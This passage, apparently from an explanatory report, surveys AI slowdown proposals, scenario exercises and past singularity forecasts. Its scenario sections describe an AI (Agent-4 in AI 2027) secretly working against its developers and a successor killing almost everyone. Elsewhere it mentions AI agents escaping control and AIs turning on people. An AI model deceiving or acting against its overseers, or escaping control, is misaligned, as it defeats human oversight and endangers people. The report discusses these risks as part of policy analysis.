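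Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, the Japanese site Mynavi News reports, and that work could speed up later models. The company also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security, and is moving more than a hundred others. These moves may affect the long-run pace of progress more than the six-week delay. A postponed training run can still use better methods when it starts, but researchers who have left capabilities work are no longer developing them.

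### Amodei's speed limit

Before these measures, Amodei (2026) argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wanted researchers to have an "extra year or two" to make the models safer before AI reached critical levels of capability. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not deceive people or act independently in ways worth studying. He now considers the models a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong.

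His essay of 30 November turns this into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and not only when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
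- A newly trained model that was much more capable than earlier ones could not help to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match.

Each of these would cover work inside the company, which present laws mostly do not. The last principle is a cap that companies could lift by proving they had adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers it to a limit on computing power, but he does not say where the thresholds should be.

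The waiting period is the only one of the five that comes with a number, so its effect is easier to work out. Suppose a capability is six model generations away. The wait applies five times, once between each generation and the next. In the first row of the table below, each generation takes six months of research. In the second, the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because AI does a growing share of the work.

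| Months until the sixth generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 36.0 | 38.3 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| Accelerating progress | 11.8 | 14.1 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

With steady progress, a 90-day wait lengthens development by about 40%. With accelerating progress, it more than doubles development time, because the last generations would otherwise take days or weeks. The wait therefore slows development most when the danger is greatest, and a government would not have to detect the acceleration first. The wait also rules out Chalmers's strictest singularity, in which infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and Amodei's longer wait allows four to six.

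These figures are upper limits on the delay because they assume that research stops during each wait, when people and older models could continue it. The rule also limits the number of generations but not the size of the step between them, so a company might make each step larger. Or it might make many small improvements, none big enough to count as a "much more capable" model. How well the rule worked would depend on how the agency defined that phrase, which Amodei leaves open.

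Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait itself. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the wait he proposes for the law, but says it is enough to prevent a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. The company may lengthen the wait. According to Diario TI, he describes all these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

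On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose that developers agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly obedient system if it were far beyond human understanding.

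*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The proposal relies on standards agreed among the companies and gives governments no specific role. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Without those details, nobody can calculate how much delay it would cause, although they can for the waiting period.

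OpenAI does suggest a way of measuring how close a model is to the limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens, if the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually came next,

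log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token. A more recent model, which scores about 0.76 (47%), began to solve open problems in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know which.

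He would set a first limit on this scale, and no company would pass it until researchers could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Researchers now rely partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and he expects to need something better. He does not say what the first limit would be or give a date.

If companies had agreed in 2023 not to train models with lower perplexity than GPT-4, they could still have made most of the progress of recent years. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, scores 150. Most of that gain came from later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks.

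Comparing companies' scores is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test set and the same division into tokens, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. That would not work for everybody, since a developer with access to the test set could train on it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a model can have a low score and still give inaccurate answers. Pachocki suggests using perplexity together with other measurements, which would help if the companies could also agree on those measurements.

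A voluntary agreement might also be illegal, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. OpenAI's plan therefore probably depends on the government more than the company acknowledges.

### The objections

Some critics think large developers want rules to keep out smaller ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sarcastic account of Amodei's plan, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that only rich companies can afford the lawyers such rules would require, and that Amodei has thought a lot about controlling AI but not the officials who could switch it off.

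The charge of protecting incumbents fits some of the proposals better than others. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but one that caught up with the frontier would then face tests and audits that its older rivals had helped to design. The waiting period would instead hold back the leader while its followers caught up, because it applies only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator that can extend a wait or block a training run can also use this power to favour one company, and Amodei says little about how to prevent that.

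Others object that rivals will not slow down, and Amodei accepts that this is a difficulty. He says that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers from each other, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead and nearly a quarter of a six-month one. An American law would bind Anthropic and its American competitors equally, but not Chinese developers. In the accelerating example above, five waits of 90 days add nearly 15 months, more than a 12-month lead. Chinese developers might then overtake, unless their own progress depended heavily on following American work or export controls held them back too. Amodei wants to keep those controls for this reason.

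thezvi thinks the Chinese threat is exaggerated and that the measures are too weak. He expects companies to write whatever risk reports the law demands, and sees little in Amodei's essay to stop a developer from passing every audit while changing nothing. Embedded evaluators could help, but he says that companies have not given them the full access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

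The evaluators' first results partly support both sides of this argument. The research group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helped. No outsider could have learned this without such access. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the published version for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI, so other researchers cannot check the estimate.

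Some critics also doubt that Anthropic means it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider the company's earlier call for a coordinated slowdown genuine, and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what it writes in its essays. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the company wrote that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

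Companies write such documents to avoid lawsuits from investors, so that sentence may reflect securities law more than Anthropic's plans. The delay is better evidence because it costs the company something, though how much is unclear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that Amodei called the delays costly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. They closed 15.9% higher that day. Investors evidently did not expect six weeks to do much harm, which is reassuring for a company considering a pause but also suggests that the pause was small.

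### Talks between the United States and China

The objection about rivals would be much weaker if China also slowed down. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. American officials also announced regular talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, when China was to host the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen.

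A hotline might prevent one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It could also make stricter agreements easier to reach, since officials who have exchanged honest reports about several accidents have some reason to believe each other about other things. Because a hotline does not restrict the training, use or release of AI, it could affect the date of a singularity only through such later agreements.

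Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while taking the problem of verification seriously. In its June report, Anthropic took the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the main treaty, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Inspectors could count missiles, but a forbidden training run may look like ordinary computing, as Korzekwa noted. An AI treaty would therefore need more intrusive inspections than the missile treaty provided.

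It is also unclear what the American side would ask for. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because he values the benefits of AI, and because he thinks people can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If he would not, agreement with China would remove only the first of his reasons, and on his terms diplomacy could at most slow the race.

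### Looking for an effect on progress

Any slowdown caused by the pauses might appear in Epoch's index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points in almost 13 months, or 15.8 points a year. Epoch estimates that the best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so there is no sign that progress had slowed by the time Astra appeared.

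Such a test could hardly have found an effect, because a short pause is almost invisible on this scale even if it works perfectly. If OpenAI's August pause had delayed Astra by a full two weeks, the rate without it would have been 16.4 points a year instead of 15.8. At 14 points a year, a complete stop reduces progress by half a point if it lasts two weeks and by 1.6 points if it lasts six. For comparison, two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points in their scores for OpenAI's o1, an older model. Astra also came out before the pauses of late September and November, so its score can't reflect them.

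Perplexity is more directly relevant because it tracks the pretraining that Anthropic postponed. OpenAI says its scores improved much faster in 2026 than before, mainly because of earlier investment in research and computing and only partly because of automation. thezvi notes a very large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further one in OpenAI's next internal model. OpenAI's pretraining therefore advanced fastest in the year it paused. The pauses may still have had an effect, since OpenAI may have stopped because its models were improving so quickly and becoming harder to control.

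The same problem affects Anthropic. If METR is right, the company's research speed doubled within a year. At that speed, a year that included six weeks with no progress would still produce 77% more progress than a year at the old speed, so a comparison of Anthropic before and after its pause would show an acceleration.

To estimate the effect of the pauses, economists would normally look for a comparison group, as the studies of GDPR and the Bell patents did. Google seems the obvious candidate. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI was restarting its training and Anthropic was postponing its own. If Google's models improved faster than theirs over the following months, the difference might measure that effect.

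A comparison with Google would be a poor measure of the pauses' effect, because the pauses probably affected Google too. Customers who could not get a new model from Anthropic may have gone to Google, giving it more money and a reason to move faster, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the effect. Or the incidents may have made Google more careful without any announcement, in which case the comparison would hide some of the effect. Companies also prepare models many months ahead, so the Gemini releases of October reflect decisions made before the pauses began. With only three companies, one unusually good model from any of them would change the result.

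OpenAI's August pause began in the same month as the EU's power to impose fines, and the company was still restarting its training when the American rule on rented computing took effect. OpenAI gave its own security problems as the reason for the slowdown, though the dates alone could suggest that European law caused it.

The best evidence of a delay is Anthropic's own schedule, because the company has said when pretraining would otherwise have begun. The start moved by at least six weeks, but the finished model may be less than six weeks late. If research on better algorithms kept tripling their efficiency each year, the same training would need about 12% less computing after six weeks, and a 90-day run would take 79 days. Anthropic would then make up 11 of the 42 days. It would make up less if the staff it moved to safety work had been responsible for many of those improvements, and more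 if it used the extra time to install additional chips.

Evaluators inside the companies could record each training run's planned and actual dates, along with the computing power and staff assigned to it. After a dozen pauses that varied in length, company and reason, these records might show how much of the lost time developers usually make up. There have been only a few pauses so far, and Anthropic may still extend its current one in January.

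## Scenario exercises and wargames

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so they provide little evidence about what a ten-year slowdown or a treaty with inspectors would do. Scenario authors try to work out the consequences of such decisions before anyone makes them. They choose a few important but uncertain factors, combine them into a handful of consistent worlds, and trace how each would develop. Unlike forecasters, whose probabilities have to add up to 100%, scenario authors may give no probabilities at all, and may include an unlikely world because governments would find it hard to cope with.

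In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published five scenarios for AI in 2030. It built them by varying AI's capability, its ownership and the constraints on it, its safety, how widely people use it, and international relations. Even with only two settings for each of these five factors, there are 32 combinations, so the office had to use judgement in choosing five. In one scenario, a company has built what may be AGI and cannot be sure that it is safe. In another, AI disappoints its investors.

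CFG, a European think tank, also places its scenarios along several dimensions, though it admits that the dimensions are loosely defined and the placement is approximate. A scenario can have more than one continuation. In *The Plateau*, a shortage of data limits progress, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open models. By 2029 this may have led to a resilient and trusted form of AI (*A Bright Winter*) or, judging by the title, to something worse (*Decentralised Mayhem*).

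Policy enters in a different place in each of four well-known exercises:

| Exercise | Where policy enters | What stays fixed | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | A committee votes on whether to keep using a suspect AI | Very fast progress up to the vote, with China close behind | None for either ending |
| Plan A (July 2026) | The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race | Wise American decisions | 5–20% that something like it happens |
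| UK scenarios for 2030 (2023) | Constraints on AI and international relations differ between scenarios | The end date | None |
| RAND's AGI report (April 2026) | Governments prepare responses and use them when warning signs appear | For the most part, continued investment and improvement | None of its own |

### A committee vote in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario AI 2027. In a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the team calls the scenario its "best guess" and says it drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback.

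In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027. That October a whistleblower reveals evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one version the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the AI's successor eventually kills almost everyone. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company builds a safer system. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) sum up the endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

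The vote affects who survives far more than when superintelligence arrives, which is around the end of 2027 if the committee continues and only a few months later if the committee slows down. The team wrote the disastrous ending first, then added the other because it wanted a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point. The second ending therefore shows that the team thinks one vote could plausibly matter, but not how often such a vote would go that way or whether slowing down at that point would work.

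Some of the scenario's political predictions can already be checked. In the scenario, the US Department of Defense starts contracting directly with the leading AI company in late 2026. OpenAI won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, more than a year earlier than predicted. The scenario also has China holding about 12% of the world's AI computing in 2026, partly through smuggled chips, with its best company about six months behind. The Federal Reserve's figure of 14% and Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months are close to these predictions, although the team mainly had to assume that the situation of early 2025 would last.

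Its boldest political prediction failed. In the story, the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and gathers the leading companies' researchers and chips into one project. In reality, ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others were still separate companies in November, looking for their own chips.

The team also expected less openness and diplomacy than there has been. In the story, OpenBrain hides its evidence about Agent-4 until somebody leaks it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own pauses in 2026. American diplomats in the story begin to consider an AI arms-control treaty in August 2027, almost a year after the United States and China actually agreed to hold regular talks.

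Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits AI 2027 with foreseeing the rapid takeover of programming by AI agents in early 2026, "plus something like the fight over Fable". The first was a successful prediction about technology. The second presumably refers to the American order in June that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, including Fable, but the words "something like" make the claim hard to check. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge. Until late 2027, nobody can test the scenario's central prediction that a government will face a dangerous AI and have to vote on what to do.

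### Ten extra years in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which governments stop a similar race and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

In Plan A, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit. In the early 2030s they raise a common ceiling on AI capability. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and use millions or billions of these systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Development restarts in 2040.

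Alexander writes that the intelligence explosion begins soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", so the ten-year difference is not an estimate of how much delay such a treaty would cause. He adds that if the AIs of the time wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved.

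The date also depends on what counts as a singularity. Kokotajlo's team expects the world economy to be growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, in the middle of the slowdown but well before the pause. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by restricting and trading computing power. Plan A would barely postpone a singularity defined by Nordhaus's threshold of 20% growth, but it would postpone one defined by superintelligence by a decade.

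*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons against a permanent pause. It would probably collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely some secret project would succeed. Alexander notes that the American–Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He adds that better chips and algorithms may eventually let a small computing centre train a dangerous AI, and that inspectors could not find every such centre.

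The team thinks inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Gan's assumption that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its speed allows a rough check. With 1.5% of its chips, a country would work about 12% as fast (√0.015 ≈ 0.12), so one year of full-speed research would take about eight years. If speed were proportional to computing, it would take 67 years. The team's answer is reasonable under either assumption, but Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, which would help the secret project. Critics especially worry that someone will publish a much more efficient way of training AI, after which 1.5% of the chips might be enough.

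Gan's model of shrinking catch-up times addresses a separate problem, whether the agreement would last five years. Computing power would grow during a pause, so under Plan A, if the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began. Kokotajlo fears that otherwise the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

Plan A's assumption that America acts wisely is more remarkable than anything in its timetable. Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably and cheat when it pays. He reports that the team finds China's consent plausible because China shares many of the United States' worries about the speed and dangers of AI. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. But a tie would require an American president to give up a lead, and nobody Qian asked in Washington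 could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. That decision looks like the hardest one, and Plan A takes it for granted. The scenario can still help explore whether a willing American government could get an agreement that its rivals would keep.

One reader who praised the project's announcement objected to the same assumption. The plan depends on political leaders accepting by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy, but the reader thought most politicians treat the two as separate. The reader also asked why no government in the story takes over the AI companies, since voters might support it and American law might allow it. Semafor reports opposition from accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly and dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

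Kokotajlo does not expect Plan A to happen. His team gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. Under current conditions, he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people. All these numbers are personal judgements. The treaty would not account for the whole difference between the two risks, because two governments able to negotiate it would probably be more careful about AI in other ways too.

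### Intelligence Rising

In a wargame, players make the decisions that a scenario's author would otherwise invent. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) traces the method to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, when officers used it to practise strategy. Companies, medical schools and governments later adopted it to rehearse competition and crises, but hardly anyone had used it to study the future of AI. The designers of the AI wargame Intelligence Rising tried early versions at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 players.

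Teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu during a race towards radically transformative AI. Each team has its own strengths, such as skill in cyberattacks. It chooses which technologies its researchers work on, announces policies, negotiates with other teams and may act in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and dice can settle actions whose success is uncertain. Players have ranged from students to people who work on AI policy.

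The designers based their conclusions on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, which other players often tested or broke. Races made the simulated world less stable, and teams playing companies did not reliably share their governments' goals. Theft and sabotage by hackers mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game completely. The designers conclude that cooperation between countries is crucial for avoiding a catastrophe, but that the players who would need to cooperate start with strong reasons to compete.

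In one early online game, the United States led an agreement to restrict AGI research, and the team playing Alphabet broke it and openly said so. The facilitator afterwards thought this unrealistic, since a company that good at cybersecurity would have worked in secret. But the team had already assigned its researchers to AGI in view of the other players, and the rules didn't allow it to hide them afterwards. The facilitator also admitted that the move had come as a surprise and that dice should have decided whether a secret project succeeded. The fate of the agreement, which is what a policymaker would want to learn about, therefore depended partly on the order of moves and the facilitator's improvisation.

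The share of games that ended in a race or an agreement could not serve as a probability, however many games were run, because all 43 used a similar picture of how AI develops and the facilitators who judged the moves also supplied the conclusions. If the rules give the first team to build AGI an overwhelming advantage, players will race, and if the rules make cheating easy to see, agreements will last longer. A better test would change one rule at a time, such as the chance of detecting a secret project, and have similar groups play both versions. Gan's model does something like this with equations, but it has no players who could surprise a facilitator, as the Alphabet team did.

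Players may also behave differently from real decision-makers. They may take risks that a president would not, because they know that nobody will die and the game will end, or because they want it to be exciting. But an official might cooperate more readily in an exercise than in office, where voters and generals would object. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, or whether they cancel out.

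### Why a convincing story is weak evidence

Another problem with written scenarios is that adding detail makes a story more believable but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations would happen. Their answer was 0.47%, over three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

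Plan A includes a payment to every American that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Including such figures is useful because it forces the writers to check that the parts fit together, but it also makes the story feel like a report of something that happened. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance of happening. Its general direction could still be right, because many other sequences could lead to the same place, but readers should not treat 2035 or 2040 as a forecast.

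Stories may also limit which policies people consider. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos: one from an institute that fears human extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress, and one from a group concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that each kind of narrative treats much of the future as settled and so leaves fewer options open. They also cite research on official AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four presented AI as inevitable. Comparing three texts cannot show that any government dropped a policy because of a story, and the manifestos are not scenario exercises. Still, the concern applies to AI 2027, which reached millions of readers, including Vice President Vance. It offered two endings, and readers could easily forget that others were possible.

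### Missing plans and warning signs

The best defence of these exercises is that they can expose gaps in plans even when their scenarios don't come true. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Officials found that the country's plans could not cope, especially in social care. The 2020 pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, so the scenario was wrong in an important respect, but the gaps were real, and the government had closed only some of them by then.

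Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that governments use AI scenarios to prepare for early AGI without first agreeing on how likely it is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. They organise the disagreement among experts around how far present methods can go, how fast AI spreads through the economy and how suddenly capabilities rise. They want security measures to depend on what AI systems can do and help for workers to depend on what happens to jobs, while investment in innovation would continue regardless of when people expect AGI.

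A government that plans like this needs warning signs that officials can check. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make it reconsider any plan based on slow progress: AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without human help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. They think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

The first sign may be close. If the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubles every four months, it would grow from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to two working weeks by about January 2027. An official might reasonably wait until AI can do two-week tasks at an 80% or 99% success rate. The required rate could change the date of the warning by a year or more, so a government would have to choose it beforehand. To detect the second sign, it would also need figures that only the AI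 companies have.

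## Dated predictions of the singularity and what they assume about policy

A government that plans around warning signs would still want to know when a singularity will arrive. Forecasters have offered many dates, and one of the most exact was 13 November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated in the journal *Science* that world population would become infinite on that day. They wrote that people would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

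Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that people differ from fruit flies because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population develops better technology and grows faster. This is the feedback in the growth models described earlier, with people in place of output. They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, which gave

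N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in mid-November 2026. The statistical error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), it was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Population on the fitted curve | Actual population |
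|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

For a generation, world population stayed at or above the curve. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall behind it only around 1993.

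The growth rate fell below the curve in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years before the total did. On the curve, the rate should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.5% in 1987, but it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and was about 1.8% by 1987.

Von Foerster and his students had also tested their method on the past. They found that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking errors made the forecast look increasingly reliable, but every test came from the period when population growth was still accelerating.

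### How far policy bent the population curve

The 1960 paper recommended a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding population constant, which would have meant cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The paper did not say how to do this, and MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds it unclear whether von Foerster and his students meant birth control or coercion. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so the prediction might have failed because governments did what the paper recommended.

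*Population Control Policies and Fertility Convergence* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2017) makes the best case for policy. The average number of children per woman fell from over five in 1960 to 2.5 in 2013. By 1976, 40 countries with 58% of the world's people had policies to reduce fertility. Rising incomes explain only part of the fall. The relationship between income and fertility in 1960 predicts about four children per woman at the average income of 2013, which leaves about 1.5 of the 2.5-child fall to other causes.

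De Silva and Tenreyro compared 37 countries, controlling for changes in income, schooling, urbanisation and infant mortality. Fertility fell by about 0.3 children more in countries that spent twice as much per person on family planning. De Silva and Tenreyro do not claim that the spending caused the larger fall, and governments may have spent more where people already wanted smaller families.

Falling fertility in Brazil and China shows how hard it is to separate policy from other causes. Brazil's military government opposed birth control in the 1970s, but charities provided it, and fertility fell faster in regions that received a television channel whose soap operas showed small, rich families. In China, fertility began to fall sharply in the early 1970s, under a programme of later marriage and fewer births. The harsher one-child policy of 1979 explains only a small part of the decline.

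De Silva and Tenreyro later built a model in which campaigns change how many children people consider normal. The American Economic Association's *Promoting smaller families* (2020) reports that fertility fell faster and further in this model than in one with fixed attitudes. It also notes that television may have changed the same attitudes without any government campaign.

Estimates of the effects of particular programmes are lower. Miller and Babiarz (2014), in *Family Planning*, reviewed long-term studies and found that programmes explained 4–20% of the fall in fertility. For a fall of 2.5 children per woman, that is 0.1 to 0.5 children. The range covers only studies that found a significant effect, so it may be too high. It could also be too low, because studies that compare places with and without a programme can miss the effect of a national campaign that reached both. The studies of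 European data protection law could similarly miss an effect on developers everywhere.

In *How Do Education and Family Planning Accelerate Fertility Decline?*, Liu and Raftery (2020) studied what made fertility fall faster than its earlier trend would suggest in 121 countries. They found that the spread of modern contraceptives had a substantially larger effect than the spread of lower secondary schooling among women. Government action doesn't explain all of this effect, since couples also had to want fewer children and researchers had to invent the pill.

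Policy probably sped up the fall in fertility without being its main cause. Even if governments caused a fifth of the fall, women would otherwise have had about three children each by 2013, and population would still have been far below the curve. Von Foerster did not start the campaign either, since India had begun its national programme in 1952 and a US presidential committee had recommended in 1959 that the country help others with theirs.

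### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

In 1904, before computers existed, the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal production. Fisher and Severini report that he later extended it to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years. The period he gave has not yet ended. He made no exception for laws or treaties because he thought they could change only who builds the machines. If an agreement between governments delayed superhuman intelligence until 2035, he would have been wrong about both the date and what such agreements can do.

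Kurzweil's best-known dates have not arrived either. He expects a computer to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it in writing cannot tell it from a person, and he has bet $20,000 on it. He puts the singularity in 2045, when he expects that year's new machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005, when he made the prediction.

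In 2001 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. A leading graphics card of that year cost $1,600 and performed about 83 trillion standard calculations per second, or 52 trillion per $1,000, which is nearly 400 times too few. Even counting the less precise calculations that AI programs can use, the card was about 50 times short. If calculations per dollar doubled every year, the prediction would come true six to nine years late. American buyers faced no legal limit on these cards, so regulation hardly explains the delay. AI models still became very capable in the meantime, so an error about hardware prices doesn't necessarily make a forecaster wrong about AI.

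Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters predict a date just before they expect to die. Their collection was small and included casual remarks, so it is better evidence that expertise had not helped than that every new prediction will fail.

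Policy may have delayed some of the predicted advances, but not by enough to explain why the predictions failed. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any work a person can do within twenty years. The British government cut its support for AI research after a critical report in 1973, and American military funding also fell. But the fastest supercomputer of 1985 performed about two billion calculations per second. A mid-range modern estimate for the brain is a million billion, or 500,000 times as many, and steady funding would not have closed that gap in time.

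### The conditions attached to current forecasts

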